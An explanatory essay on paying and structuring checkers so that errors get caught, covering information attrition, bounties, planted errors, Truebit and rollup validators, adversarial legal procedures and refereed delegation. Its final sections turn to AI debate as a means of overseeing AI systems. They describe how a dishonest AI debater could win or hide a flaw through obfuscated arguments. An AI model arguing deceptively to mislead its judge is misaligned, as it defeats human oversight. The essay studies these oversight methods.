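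The chain has only one checker at each level. In a footnote, Strulovici says that having two or more might make collusion harder, though they would then have to agree on a finding. Collusion was harder with Kofman and Lawarrée's pair of checkers because the agent had to split his bribe. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out cross-auditing by rivals who examine the same work at the same time.

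### Evidence that runs out

A chain can fail even without bribes, because each check may use up some of the evidence. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici assumes that somebody reliably delivers whatever rewards and punishments the principal promises, up to some limit. He calls the checkers non-ethical, meaning that their payoffs may depend on what everyone reports but never directly on the truth.

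Athletes who take a doping test typically give two samples, A and B. If sample A tests positive, the agency that stores sample B tests it too. No sample is left after that, so nobody can contradict the second agency. It can report a positive result if it would gain publicity from one, or a clean result if a sports body is pressing for that. If it has no preference, it has no reason to pay for the test. Its report therefore doesn't depend on what is in sample B. The agency with sample A knows this, so it gains nothing from reporting accurately, and neither agency runs a test.

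Strulovici uses the term "information attrition" for the loss of evidence. Its causes include tests that consume what they examine, decay, deliberate destruction and social pressure. For example, if some researchers claim that a drug harms people, running another trial may become politically impossible.

More samples don't solve the problem. Even with 1,000, a checker will use one only if a later checker may use another and show whether he told the truth. If the checks continued, one sample would eventually be left, and its holder, like the one with sample B, would have no later checker to test his report. Everyone foresees this, so no one tests even the first sample. All 1,000 go unused because the checkers expect a shortage that never happens. Strulovici calls this the paradox of virtual attrition.

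His first theorem generalizes this. It sets a minimum for the probability that at least one piece of evidence exists, another for at least two, and so on. If the actual probability falls below any of these minimums, nobody investigates in any equilibrium, whatever the payment scheme. If payments can vary by at most 100 and an investigation costs 10, the minimum for the first piece is 10%, because a smaller chance of changing a payment by 100 isn't worth 10. Nobody investigates if the amount of evidence has a known maximum, since there is no chance of finding one piece more than that. The result also applies to witnesses who learn something for free, provided that each discovery makes it likelier that nothing remains. They have no cost to recover, but small private preferences about what to say are enough to sway them once later reports give them little reason to tell the truth.

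By the second theorem, honest checking is possible even with limited evidence if the chance that more remains never falls below some fixed level, however much the checkers have found. For example, if that chance is always nine in ten, a principal can design payments that get people to investigate even though there are only ten pieces of evidence on average, but he cannot do so if there are exactly 1,000. As in Levine and Modica's audits, a checker can be honest as long as he never knows that he is the last.

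The payments reward a checker when later checkers' reports support his. In the simplest case, evidence is unlimited and each checker reports "yes" or "no" to the same question. The investigation stops once the reports have made the public nearly certain of either answer. A checker who said "yes" gets a reward if it stops at "yes" and pays a fine if it stops at "no". Suppose a checker who hasn't looked expects a 25% chance that the investigation will end at "yes" after he says "yes". A reward of 30 and a fine of 10 then bring him nothing on average. If he looks and finds evidence for "yes", he may put the chance at 40%, and the same terms bring him 6 on average. The principal can scale up both amounts until the expected gain outweighs the effort of looking. Even a checker whose "no" would end the investigation has a reason to look, because a "yes" would keep it open and let others test his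 report.

A crime scene contains a limited number of traces, and each investigator may remove, spoil or plant some. Mathematical proofs and the weight of an electron, by contrast, can be checked repeatedly without using up the evidence. Strulovici's historical example is the fire at the German parliament in February 1933, which the Nazis blamed on communists and used to obtain emergency powers. The state beheaded the man it convicted. All but one of the Nazi storm troopers whom historians later suspected died in the purge known as the Night of the Long Knives. The historian Fritz Tobias, who argued influentially that the convicted man had acted alone, kept an affidavit from a former storm trooper that contradicted this account. The press published it only in 2019. Strulovici thinks the case for Nazi involvement now rests largely on that one man's statement.

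Laboratories can copy DNA from a crime scene, which gives later checkers plenty to test, but each copy has any fault that was in the original. Over fifteen years, investigators in Germany, Austria and France found the same DNA at 40 crime scenes and attributed it to a serial killer, the "Phantom of Heilbronn", but it came from a woman who worked in the factory that made their cotton swabs. A laboratory would have got the same result however many times it repeated the test.

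Taken literally, the first theorem also implies that learning through intermediaries fails in much of experimental psychology, because an experiment changes the people who take part and the supply of people is finite. Strulovici applies the theorem there himself, but says he isn't claiming that such learning fails in practice. In his model, it fails only when four conditions hold together: the checkers don't care about the truth, the evidence runs out, no later event reveals the truth to everyone, and the checkers report one after another.

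### Reporting at the same time

Cross-auditing can remove the last of these conditions. Two laboratories could test their samples simultaneously and report to a central agency, which would reward them if their results matched and punish them if they didn't. Strulovici accepts that honest testing may then be an equilibrium, but he sees several problems. The agency might want a particular result and tell the laboratories what to report, so somebody would have to monitor the agency. An athlete whom both laboratories accused would have no sample left for an appeal. Investigators are also hard to keep apart when they visit the same crime scene and question the same witnesses. If there is only one murder weapon, only one of them can find it, so honest reports won't match.

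A more basic problem is that both laboratories can always report "clean" without testing anything, collect their rewards for matching, and save the cost of the tests. Strulovici adds that even a little uncertainty about what the other laboratory will do may destroy the honest equilibrium, though he leaves this to later work.

Kofman and Lawarrée's reward for exposing a colleague would remove this equilibrium, but it depends on hard evidence. A laboratory that has used up its sample may have no evidence beyond its own report. The agency can then see that two results differ but not which laboratory to punish. Tests are therefore much more useful to rival checkers if they leave a record others can examine as well as a verdict.

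A few checkers could instead take turns reporting on the same question, which is closer to Hurwicz's loop. Each would privately know how much evidence he had already used up. Strulovici expects attrition to do similar damage here, but he hasn't proved it.

### Believing that somebody is honest

The chain can also recover if people believe that some of the checkers are ethical. If everyone thinks the agency with sample B reports truthfully, the principal can hold the agency with sample A to account for any discrepancy, which gives that agency a reason to test its sample honestly. Even if the belief is wrong and the report on sample B is worthless, the report on sample A will still be sound.

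An honest second agency cannot discipline the first if everyone believes it is corrupt, and the public will ignore what it reports. Two citizens who trust none of the investigators can read the same findings about a politician and reasonably keep opposite opinions of him. Strulovici concludes that a loss of trust in institutions does practical harm because it removes a reason for the remaining checkers to do their work.

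The belief that a later checker will be honest can be weak if the principal can afford large rewards and punishments. If the chance of honesty is only one in twenty, they must be roughly twenty times as large, and if it is one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times as large.

This makes it worthwhile to select or train people who care about the truth, especially where evidence is scarce. Strulovici suggests this may be why people swear oaths in court but not in physics, though he offers no data. But the earlier checkers need only a later report that depends on the truth, so an event that reveals the truth, or an error the principal planted himself, could take the honest checker's place.

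## Who keeps looking when errors are rare?

An honest checker whom nobody tries to bribe may still stop looking, simply because he hardly ever finds anything. Suppose a principal pays a bounty R for each confirmed error and nothing otherwise. A share e of the items contains an error, a careful check finds it with probability λ, and checking an item costs c. A check then earns eλR on average, so it is worth doing only if

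eλR > c, or e > c / (λR).

With c = 1, λ = 0.8 and R = 50, the threshold is 2.5%. If one item in a hundred contains an error, a check earns 0.40 on average and costs 1, so the checker stops checking and every error gets through. If the people doing the work are careful only when someone checks it, their error rate will then rise above 2.5%, and checking will be profitable again. A bounty alone therefore cannot keep the error rate below 2.5%, because checking loses money at any lower rate.

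The principal can lower the threshold by raising the bounty. For errors that occur once in 10,000 items, he would have to offer 12,500. This costs him no more per check on average, since he pays it rarely. But large bounties make false accusations and staged errors more tempting.

### Free-riding on a good rival

Now suppose an equally able rival checks every item, and the two miss errors independently. If they split the bounty for errors that both find, the first checker collects 50 for an error the rival missed and 25 for one the rival also found. The rival finds four errors in five, so each error the first checker finds earns 30 on average, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 4.2%. If the principal pays only for errors the rival missed, the average falls to 10 and the threshold is 12.5%. Under that rule, a rival who catches 95% of errors would raise the threshold to 50%.

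A checker has less reason to look when his rival is good, because there are fewer errors left to find. Paying the second checker only for errors the first one missed saves money, since the principal pays him for just 16% of all errors, the ones that would otherwise have gone unreported. But then nobody will do the second check unless errors are common. Splitting the bounty keeps the second checker interested at lower error rates, but the principal then also pays him for errors that the first checker would have reported anyway.

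The rival can reason in the same way, so he may not check every item either. At an error rate of 3%, a single checker would always look and would catch 80% of the errors. Two checkers who split the bounty cannot both cover their costs if they both always look. If they agree that only one of them will look, the principal still learns of 80% of the errors. If each has to guess what the other will do, in equilibrium each looks about 42% of the time and together they catch only 56%, so the principal learns of fewer errors than with a single checker.

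### Faults committed on purpose

When people commit fraud for profit, how often they do it depends on how often the checker looks, and vice versa. Neither side can settle into a fixed habit, because a checker who always looked would deter all fraud and so have no reason to look. Once he stopped, fraud would become profitable. The equilibrium of this inspection game is therefore mixed, with each side acting at random, using probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its choices.

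Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, solved a game in which one party publishes the result of a computation and leaves a deposit, which goes to a checker who proves the result false. Suppose an undetected fraud gains 100, the deposit is 50, and a check costs 1 and always detects fraud. Fraud breaks even on average if the checker checks two-thirds of the results, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 100 balances a two-in-three chance of losing 50. Checking breaks even if one result in fifty is false. In equilibrium, therefore, 2% of results are false and a third of these go undetected, or 0.67% of all results.

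Doubling the deposit, and with it the checker's reward, makes him look less often. Fraud becomes riskier, so false results fall to 1%. That leaves the checker less to find, so he looks only half the time, and undetected false results fall to 0.5% of all results. The principal would do better to leave the deposit at 50 and fine the checker 50 for each false result he lets through. That also cuts false results to 1%, but the checker still looks two times in three because the fraudster's stakes haven't changed, so only 0.33% get through. The principal can impose the fine only if somebody discovers the fraud the checker missed.

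In this game, extra checkers do harm. Mamageishvili and Felten give an example in which a fraudster could steal $1 billion, his deposit is $1 million, each checker has $100,000 at stake and a check costs $1. A single checker looks 99.9% of the time. With twelve, each looks about 44% of the time, and the chance that at least one looks is still 99.9%. But false results rise from about 0.9 to 5.3 per million, because checkers who find the same fraud share the deposit, so fraud must be more frequent for checking to be worthwhile. If a volunteer with no stake joins a single staked checker, the volunteer never looks.

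Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a system should have as few checkers as possible, though perhaps more than one, in case one goes offline. They expect real systems to be safer than the model, since some checkers are altruistic or care about their reputation.

### Planted errors

If real errors are too rare to make checking worthwhile, the principal can plant some. Suppose one item in 1,000 contains a real error. If he secretly plants errors in another 2.5% of the items and pays the usual bounty of 50 for them, a check covers its cost again. The checker can't tell planted errors from real ones, so he has to look for both. The principal removes the planted ones afterwards. Mamageishvili and Felten also mention that a designer who published false results himself, more often than the threshold, would get the checker to look every time.

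Planting errors doesn't make checking cheaper, because the principal still pays about 1 per item in bounties, which is what a check costs. He spends about 1,000 to catch an average of 0.8 real errors, which is worthwhile if an uncaught error would cost him more than 1,250. He also learns how good the checker is, because he knows how many errors he planted and can count how many the checker reported.

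A checker who is paid a bounty can still report an error in every item. Rahman illustrates this problem with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Unless Bob counts, he doesn't know which report will get him paid.

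In the general version, an owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working and monitoring each take 1 unit of effort, and only Robinson can see what Friday does.

The owner secretly tells Friday either to work or to shirk, and usually tells him to work. When the owner sends Robinson to check on Friday, he pays Robinson only if the report matches the instruction. If the owner tells Friday to work nine times in ten, Robinson's pay is as follows.

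| Secret instruction to Friday | Robinson reports work | Robinson reports shirking |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** (nine times in ten) | 1.11 | 0 |
| **Shirk** (one time in ten) | 0 | 10 |

If Robinson looks, his report always matches, so he earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of looking. If he stays at home, he also earns 1 on average, whether he always reports work or always reports shirking. The payments in the table therefore leave him indifferent between looking and guessing, and any increase in both makes looking more profitable. If both are 10% higher, he earns 1.2 by looking and 1.1 by guessing.

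The owner pays Friday only after telling him to work, sending Robinson to check, and hearing from Robinson that Friday worked. If the owner sends Robinson one time in four, a payment of 4 just covers Friday's effort. Friday doesn't know when Robinson is coming, so he works whenever the owner tells him to.

The owner can't achieve his ideal, in which Friday always works and Robinson never has to look. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right answer without looking, and Friday, knowing this, would shirk. But the owner can get as close as he likes by making both the visits and the instructions to shirk rarer and the payments larger. Rahman calls such an outcome virtually enforceable. If the owner tells Friday to shirk only once in 1,000 days, he must pay Robinson 1,000 for catching it. An owner who can pay at most 50 must order shirking at least once in 50 days, so a limit on payments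 sets a minimum rate of faults. Unlike with an ordinary bounty, the owner knows about these faults because he ordered them.

Rahman also uses the contract to address the problem of every monitor needing another monitor. If Robinson skimps on his job in a way that the owner's tests can't detect, his reports must be just as likely to be right as before, whatever Friday does. The owner can still use them to catch Friday shirking, so nobody needs to watch for that kind of skimping. If skimping does change the reports, the owner can expose it with some instruction to Friday and make it unprofitable. The chain of monitors can then stop at Robinson, provided the owner can pay enough and keeps his instructions secret.

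The contract's weak point is its reliance on secrecy, because Friday can tell Robinson what his instructions were, and then neither has to make an effort. Rahman concedes that the contract isn't robust to such collusion, but points out that keeping quiet is also an equilibrium, since talking doesn't itself change their payoffs or commit them to anything.

The owner and Friday might also collude against Robinson. Suppose Friday works, Robinson truthfully reports it, and the owner then claims that he had ordered Friday to shirk. Robinson loses his pay, and the other two can share it. Rahman's basic contract excludes this by assuming that the instructions are verifiable. He notes that if Friday were the owner, he would have a reason to disobey his own instruction to avoid paying Robinson. An owner and a worker who split their gains have much the same incentive. If the owner gave a third party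 a sealed record of the instruction beforehand, this would protect Robinson from a false claim about it, but not from Friday ignoring the instruction with the owner's approval.

Telling Friday to shirk also wastes work. Rahman suggests that the owner could instead ask him to do something harmless, such as wearing socks of a different colour. This works only if Robinson can't check the socks without also seeing whether Friday is working, because otherwise he will check the socks and not the work.

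The same risk arises wherever planted errors differ from real ones. Rahman lists many such tests in use. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposed images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens and had people smuggle weapons past the inspectors. Government investigators took nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Police departments left wallets with marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the money. An inspector who sees the same few bomb images every month may learn to spot those images without getting better at spotting bombs. A principal can also plant only the kinds of error he has thought of.

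### Truebit's forced errors

The problem is especially clear in blockchains, because anonymous strangers do the checking and nobody can see whether they looked. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together without a central authority. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum in its early years, participants called miners raced to add the next batch of transactions, and the winner earned new coins. The other miners were supposed to verify the winner's batch without pay. Those who verified it fell behind in the race, while those who skipped the check might build on an invalid batch and lose their own reward. Loi Luu and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), the dilemma caused a split in the Bitcoin ledger that July that temporarily disrupted the network.

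Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system that lets Ethereum users buy computations too large for the blockchain. A solver chosen by lottery does the computation, and anyone who leaves a deposit can check and challenge the answer. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the blockchain can run. To give checkers something to find, Truebit makes the solver publish a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000, and a checker who challenges this forced error wins a jackpot.

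Nobody in the system is supposed to know in advance which tasks have a forced error. The solver first prepares a right and a wrong answer and commits to both in scrambled form. The blockchain then produces a random number, which together with the solver's secret number decides whether the error is due. The solver now knows which answer to put forward, but checkers find out whether an error was due only when the time for challenges is over. The scrambling helps to make the wrong answer look as convincing as the right one, and the customer still receives the right one.

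If a check costs 1, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 to cover the 999 checks that win nothing. Customers fund the jackpot through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner put at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, so a $10 task would carry a tax of $50 to $500. The tax is so high partly because of how checkers share the jackpot. With an equal split, a checker could increase his share by challenging under several names. Truebit prevents this by halving the total with each additional challenge, so a checker who adds a second name loses more from the smaller jackpot than he gains from the larger share. But two honest checkers also get only a quarter of the full jackpot each, instead of half, so a rival discourages a checker even more than under an equal split.

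An attacker who doesn't care about the jackpot and wants the system to accept a false answer can exploit this rule. He waits for a forced error and challenges it a hundred times, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. Disappointed checkers leave, and he submits his false answer when nobody is checking. Under the proposed defence, checkers pick tasks at random and estimate their income from the tax rate and the number of active checkers, not from the last jackpot. If an average of five honest checkers pick each task, the chance that at least one checks a given task is over 99%.

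Reviewers found other ways a solver could make checkers lose interest. He could publish his secret number early when no forced error was due, showing everyone that there was no jackpot to win. Under an amendment, a solver who does this loses his deposit, half of which is burned and half given to whoever reports him. A solver with a forced error could also make both of his answers wrong, since nobody would bother to check the second one once the jackpot was gone. Under the amended rules, checkers must choose which of the two answers to challenge before they know which one he will put forward.

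Truebit does not let two solvers work on the same task, although comparing their answers would be the most obvious form of cross-auditing. If only one solver had a forced error, anyone could see that the answers differed, challenge both, and win the jackpot without checking anything. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces forced errors with this comparison. Several solvers do the same task, and a dispute begins if their answers differ. Each solver must submit an answer, so none can skip the work and stay silent, but the scheme then needs protection against solvers who share their results.

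### Paying people to watch a rollup

Optimistic rollups are the systems that now depend most on such checkers. They process transactions outside Ethereum, post the results to it, and treat each result as correct unless somebody challenges it within a set period, usually a week. One attentive checker, or validator, is enough to stop a theft. But as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues point out in *One Node, Two Roles* (2026), validators typically earn nothing as long as every result is correct.

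Arbitrum, one of the two largest optimistic rollups, introduced a dispute system called BoLD on its main network, Arbitrum One, in February 2025. Anyone may now post or dispute a result there. Posting one requires a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, or about $9.8 million at the price that Anchuri and colleagues use. The forum proposal for BoLD, *AIP*, describes all Arbitrum nodes as watchtowers that can catch fraudulent claims and "act if so desired". A later update added an incentive to act, a "defender's bounty" of 1% of the confiscated bonds for those who put up bonds in a dispute. Arbitrum says the rest goes to the treasury. Honest parties also get their transaction fees back, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party gas costs in Arbtrum BoLD*.

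A bounty of 1% of a 3,600-ether bond is 36 ether, or about $98,000. Anchuri and colleagues put the cost of running a node at about $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year. A lone watcher would break even by winning one dispute every eleven years. Ten watchers who shared each bounty would need to win about one dispute a year between them. A validator who also keeps $9.8 million tied up loses about $56 an hour in interest at 5%, so he would need to win about five disputes a year without sharing the bounty.

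It is hard to establish how many real disputes there have been. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* illustrates a dispute with events from a test network. An absence of disputes would also be poor evidence that anyone is watching, since a rollup with no watchers would have no disputes either.

Besides the bounty, Arbitrum offers a service fee to honest parties who post results. The Arbitrum Foundation says the fee is modelled on what Ethereum pays its own validators, about 3% to 4% of the bond a year. Because the fee is for posting correct results, it gives those parties a reason to do the computation. The foundation also runs its own node with money from the Arbitrum community. Some users have enough money in a rollup to watch it for their own sake, as Teutsch and Reitwießner expected for tasks with high stakes. Optimism, the developer of another rollup system, supplies software that monitors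 disputes, challenges invalid results and collects the bonds it wins.

A low bounty makes fraud more costly, because a fraudster who sees that he is about to be caught can challenge himself from a second account and win back the challenger's share of his deposit. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, examine how to pay honest challengers enough and still make fraud costly. Suppose finding a fraud costs each challenger 1 and pursuing it costs 5. If only one challenger wins, chosen at random, the reward must be at least 15 with ten challengers and 105 with a hundred, because each challenger's wins must also cover the cost of his losses. If challengers can buy their place in the queue, no reward is large enough. Competitive bidding removes the winner's profit, and a fraudster who sells the places himself can always put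 an accomplice first.

Lee and colleagues favour paying every successful challenger an equal share, since being first then brings almost no advantage. But every challenger bears the cost of pursuing the fraud, so the reward in the example rises to 60 for ten challengers and 600 for a hundred. Their conditions can be met only if the fraudster's deposit is large enough to cover the reward.

Another approach is to pay validators for checking, whether or not they find errors. In a scheme by Mamageishvili and Felten, a validator occasionally has to post a short message, and he can find out whether it is his turn only by computing the rollup's latest result. He puts the result into a formula together with a secret that differs for each validator, and he must respond if the output falls below a set number. If he doesn't, he loses his stake. Suppose a check costs 1, the payment for responding is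 20 after expenses, and the stake is 80. Checking is then better than idling if his turn comes more than 1% of the time, but the job is worth taking only if it comes more than 5% of the time. *Looking for Attention*, a 2025 paper, also proposes randomized attention tests for rollup validators.

Such tests show that somebody did the computation, but not how many people did. An operator can register under many names and answer for all of them with one node. Anchuri and colleagues calculate when this is unprofitable. If a node costs c, each additional name costs d, and the total reward doesn't shrink as names are added, an equilibrium with one name per operator can support at most 1 + 2d/c operators. If a node costs $1 an hour and the proofs that each name must submit cost $0.91, the maximum for Arbitrum One is two.

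Each proof shows that the operator has a record of values from the computation. Making that record sixteen times as long would raise the maximum to 29, but only because each name would cost more. The rollup could instead reduce the total reward once the number of names passes a target. With a target of 30 and a reward of $90 an hour, thirty operators with one name each would make a profit of $1.09 an hour apiece, and none would gain by adding a name. But fifteen operators with two names each would make $3.18 apiece and would also have no reason to change. The rollup would then be paying the same $90 an hour for half as many operators to look for errors.

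## Can rivals' arguments lead a less expert judge to the truth?

The blockchain that settles a rollup dispute runs only the single step to which the two sides narrow their disagreement, because it could never rerun the whole computation. Similarly, if rivals have to answer each other's objections, a judge who knows less than they do might need to understand only the point on which they finally differ. The regress of checkers could then stop with someone who could not have checked the work alone. Economists have studied when this works for courts and buyers, and computer scientists have studied it for programs and for arguments between AI systems.

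### What opposed parties disclose

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that a decision-maker will learn everything relevant if interested parties compete to persuade him. They assumed that the parties can withhold what they know but cannot lie. They found that competition is not always necessary or sufficient for the decision-maker to learn everything relevant.

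Suppose a seller can either prove the quality of his product, on a scale from 1 to 5, or say nothing. If the buyer assumes that silent sellers have average products, worth 3, sellers of 4s and 5s have a reason to prove their quality. Silence then implies a quality between 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so the seller of a 3 speaks up too, and after him the seller of a 2. Only the seller of a 1 stays silent, so the buyer can infer the quality of any product without hearing from a rival. But the buyer has to know that the seller has the proof and wants a high price, and he has to follow the reasoning to its end.

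A naive buyer who assumes a product's quality is 3 unless somebody shows him otherwise will overpay for a 1 or a 2. He is helped by adding someone who wants a low price, but not by adding a second person who wants a high one, however hard the two on the high side compete. The seller will prove the quality if it is above 3, and his opponent will prove it if it is below 3. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement of the general condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Opposed interests can therefore make up for a judge's naivety, but only if the parties already have the evidence and can show it at no cost.

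### Why two partisans may look harder than one neutral investigator

Evidence usually takes effort to find. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why a principal might prefer to have two people argue for opposite causes instead of asking one neutral person to investigate both. In their basic model, the principal can pay investigators according to the decision he makes, but not according to the evidence they bring.

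Say a board can expand a factory, close it or leave it alone. A search for evidence favouring expansion costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a search for evidence favouring closure. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the board acts on it. If both kinds turn up, or neither, it leaves the factory alone.

Suppose each search for evidence costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator who is paid only when the board changes something has a 40% chance of being paid if he makes one search. Making both raises his chance to only 48%, because the second search may turn up evidence that cancels the first. The board must therefore offer him 12.5 to get both searches done, which costs it 6 on average. Two advocates, each paid only if the board decides his way, have a 24% chance each, since one must find his evidence and the other must not. A payment of about 4.17 covers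 an advocate's search, so the board pays 2 on average for the same two searches. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no payment of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to make both.

A single investigator working for both sides would also be tempted to suppress evidence. If he found both kinds, he could hide one and collect his pay. An advocate will also suppress evidence against his side, but his opponent is looking for that evidence. Advocates also have less opportunity to free-ride than two checkers hunting for the same errors, because neither can leave his half of the work to the other.

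The saving depends on the pay restriction. If the board could pay 2.5 for each piece of evidence, whichever side it supported, one investigator would do both searches for an average of 2. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself and still concludes that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially as advocates.

### Drawing conclusions from silence

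A judge can learn even from both sides' failure to prove anything. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compared an inquisitorial procedure, in which the arbitrator investigates for himself, with an adversarial one, in which the parties make their cases. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

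In a simple example, a dispute is equally likely to favour A or B. If A is in the right, he can prove it 80% of the time. If B is in the right, he can prove it only 20% of the time. Each hides any evidence against himself. When neither produces evidence, the chance that B is in the right is 80%, because A would probably have proved his case if he had one. An arbitrator who always rules for B when there is no evidence is wrong in only 10% of all cases. If he instead investigated for himself and found the truth half the time, the average of the two parties' rates, he would have to guess in the other half and would be wrong in 25% of cases. The advantage comes from putting the burden of proof on the party better able to meet it, so the arbitrator has to know which party that is. If each party could prove his case half the time, the two procedures would do equally well here.

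Other models are less favourable to rivalry. In Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, the adversarial verdict rests on the difference between each party's most favourable evidence, while the inquisitor averages a sample. Neither procedure is always better. The parties know more, but the judge sees only the extremes, and a party who can afford to search more documents will tend to find more extreme evidence. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, drop the assumption of hard evidence and let each party distort the evidence at a cost. In their equilibrium, a party testifies alone if the evidence strongly favours it, and neither testifies if the evidence is close to what the judge already expected.

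*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2000) compared the two procedures in the laboratory. Questioning by the judge was more likely to bring out a hidden fact when only one side knew it, but questioning by the parties worked better when the other side had some clue to it. An opponent can expose a fact only if he suspects there is something to ask about, a weaker requirement than Milgrom and Roberts's assumption that he can prove it.

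### Halving a dispute until one step is left

When the question is what a computer program outputs, rivals can almost entirely make up for a judge's weakness. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how a client whose computer is too weak to run a program can send it to several servers instead. If their answers match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee, who can be the client, works out which server is wrong without running the program. The researchers called this refereed delegation, built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

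Suppose the program takes a million steps and two servers report different answers. They started from the same state, meaning the complete contents of the machine's memory and processor, and ended in different ones, so there must be a first step at which they diverged. The referee asks each server for a hash of its state after step 500,000. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash. If the hashes match, the servers diverged after that step; otherwise, they diverged at or before it. Either way, the referee can rule out half of the steps. The referee then asks about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about twenty rounds narrow a million steps to one.

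If, for example, the dishonest server falsified step 700,000, the two servers will agree at 500,000, disagree at 750,000 and agree at 625,000. They end up agreeing about the state after step 699,999 and disagreeing about the state after step 700,000. The referee runs that one step and sees who is right. The servers send him only the few words of memory that the step reads and writes, rather than the whole memory. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how the hash can take the form of a Merkle tree, which lets a server prove what any single word of memory contains.

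The judge needs only one honest server to reach the truth. All of that server's hashes are correct, so any state the two servers agree on is correct. The disputed step therefore starts from a correct state, and only the honest server's result follows from it. The dishonest server can choose where to start giving false answers, or change its answers partway through, but it always ends up defending one false step. A majority vote would fail if most of the servers were dishonest.

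If every server is dishonest, the method fails in one of two ways. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, note that if the servers all give different false answers, the referee will catch every server but one and accept that one's answer. If they all agree on the same false answer, there is no dispute and the referee never checks it. The method therefore needs at least one honest server, but a weak referee can use it without knowing which server that is.

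Refereed delegation also assumes that honest servers always get the same result. Arun and colleagues' *Verde* adapts it to the training of neural networks, where this often isn't so, because computers round off their results and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. With three significant figures, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Two honest servers could therefore disagree, and the referee would rule against whichever one had different hardware from his own. *Verde* comes with a software library that keeps the order of operations the same on all hardware, which makes the servers' records exactly reproducible. They can therefore be checked repeatedly, unlike a doping sample, which is used up by testing.

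Running the Llama-3.1-1B language model with this library takes about 60% longer on one common chip. At least two servers must do the work, so the client pays for it at least twice. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of the computation alone. A cryptographic proof that a single server did the work correctly costs at least 10,000 times as much as the work itself. Their referee has to compute only one operation in the network, using about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

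*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea beyond rerunning programs. A learner assesses how good certain models are by consulting two competing experts, one of whom is honest. The experts may have more computing power than the learner or may already know the right answers. The learner can then judge the models more accurately and with far fewer resources than it could alone.

### From programs to arguments

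Most work is not a list of steps that a machine can run. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed replacing the referee with a human judge. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, the judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers would use the verdicts as training rewards, so that the systems learn to give answers they can defend against an equally able opponent.

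*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. One system writes the code, and the other says that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes one line of the trace, which relies on a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. The judge can check which version is installed without reading the rest of the code.

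The theoretical case for debate is similar to the argument about halving a dispute, but covers much harder problems. One example is the claim that White can force a win in a chess position within ten turns, where Black always has thirty possible replies. To check every line of play, a judge would have to look at about 590 trillion sequences of replies. In a debate, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, but may need an astronomical amount of time.

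They also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters with opposite answers chose the pixels. The theorem assumes perfect play, but real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one could win.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The halving method works because an honest server has run the program and can confirm every step. But an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it arose in debate experiments.

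Her example concerns prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but no known method can quickly find its factors if it is the product of two large primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but his opponent has to guess which claim to challenge. Whichever range she chooses, he divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. Over five rounds, she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing the range that contains the factor every time.

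In a 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided this problem by requiring the debater who makes a claim to write out the whole argument for it in a form the judge could check. An efficient honest debater can then always win. But the debate loses one of its main advantages, because someone must now document every piece of the code, not just the line in dispute.

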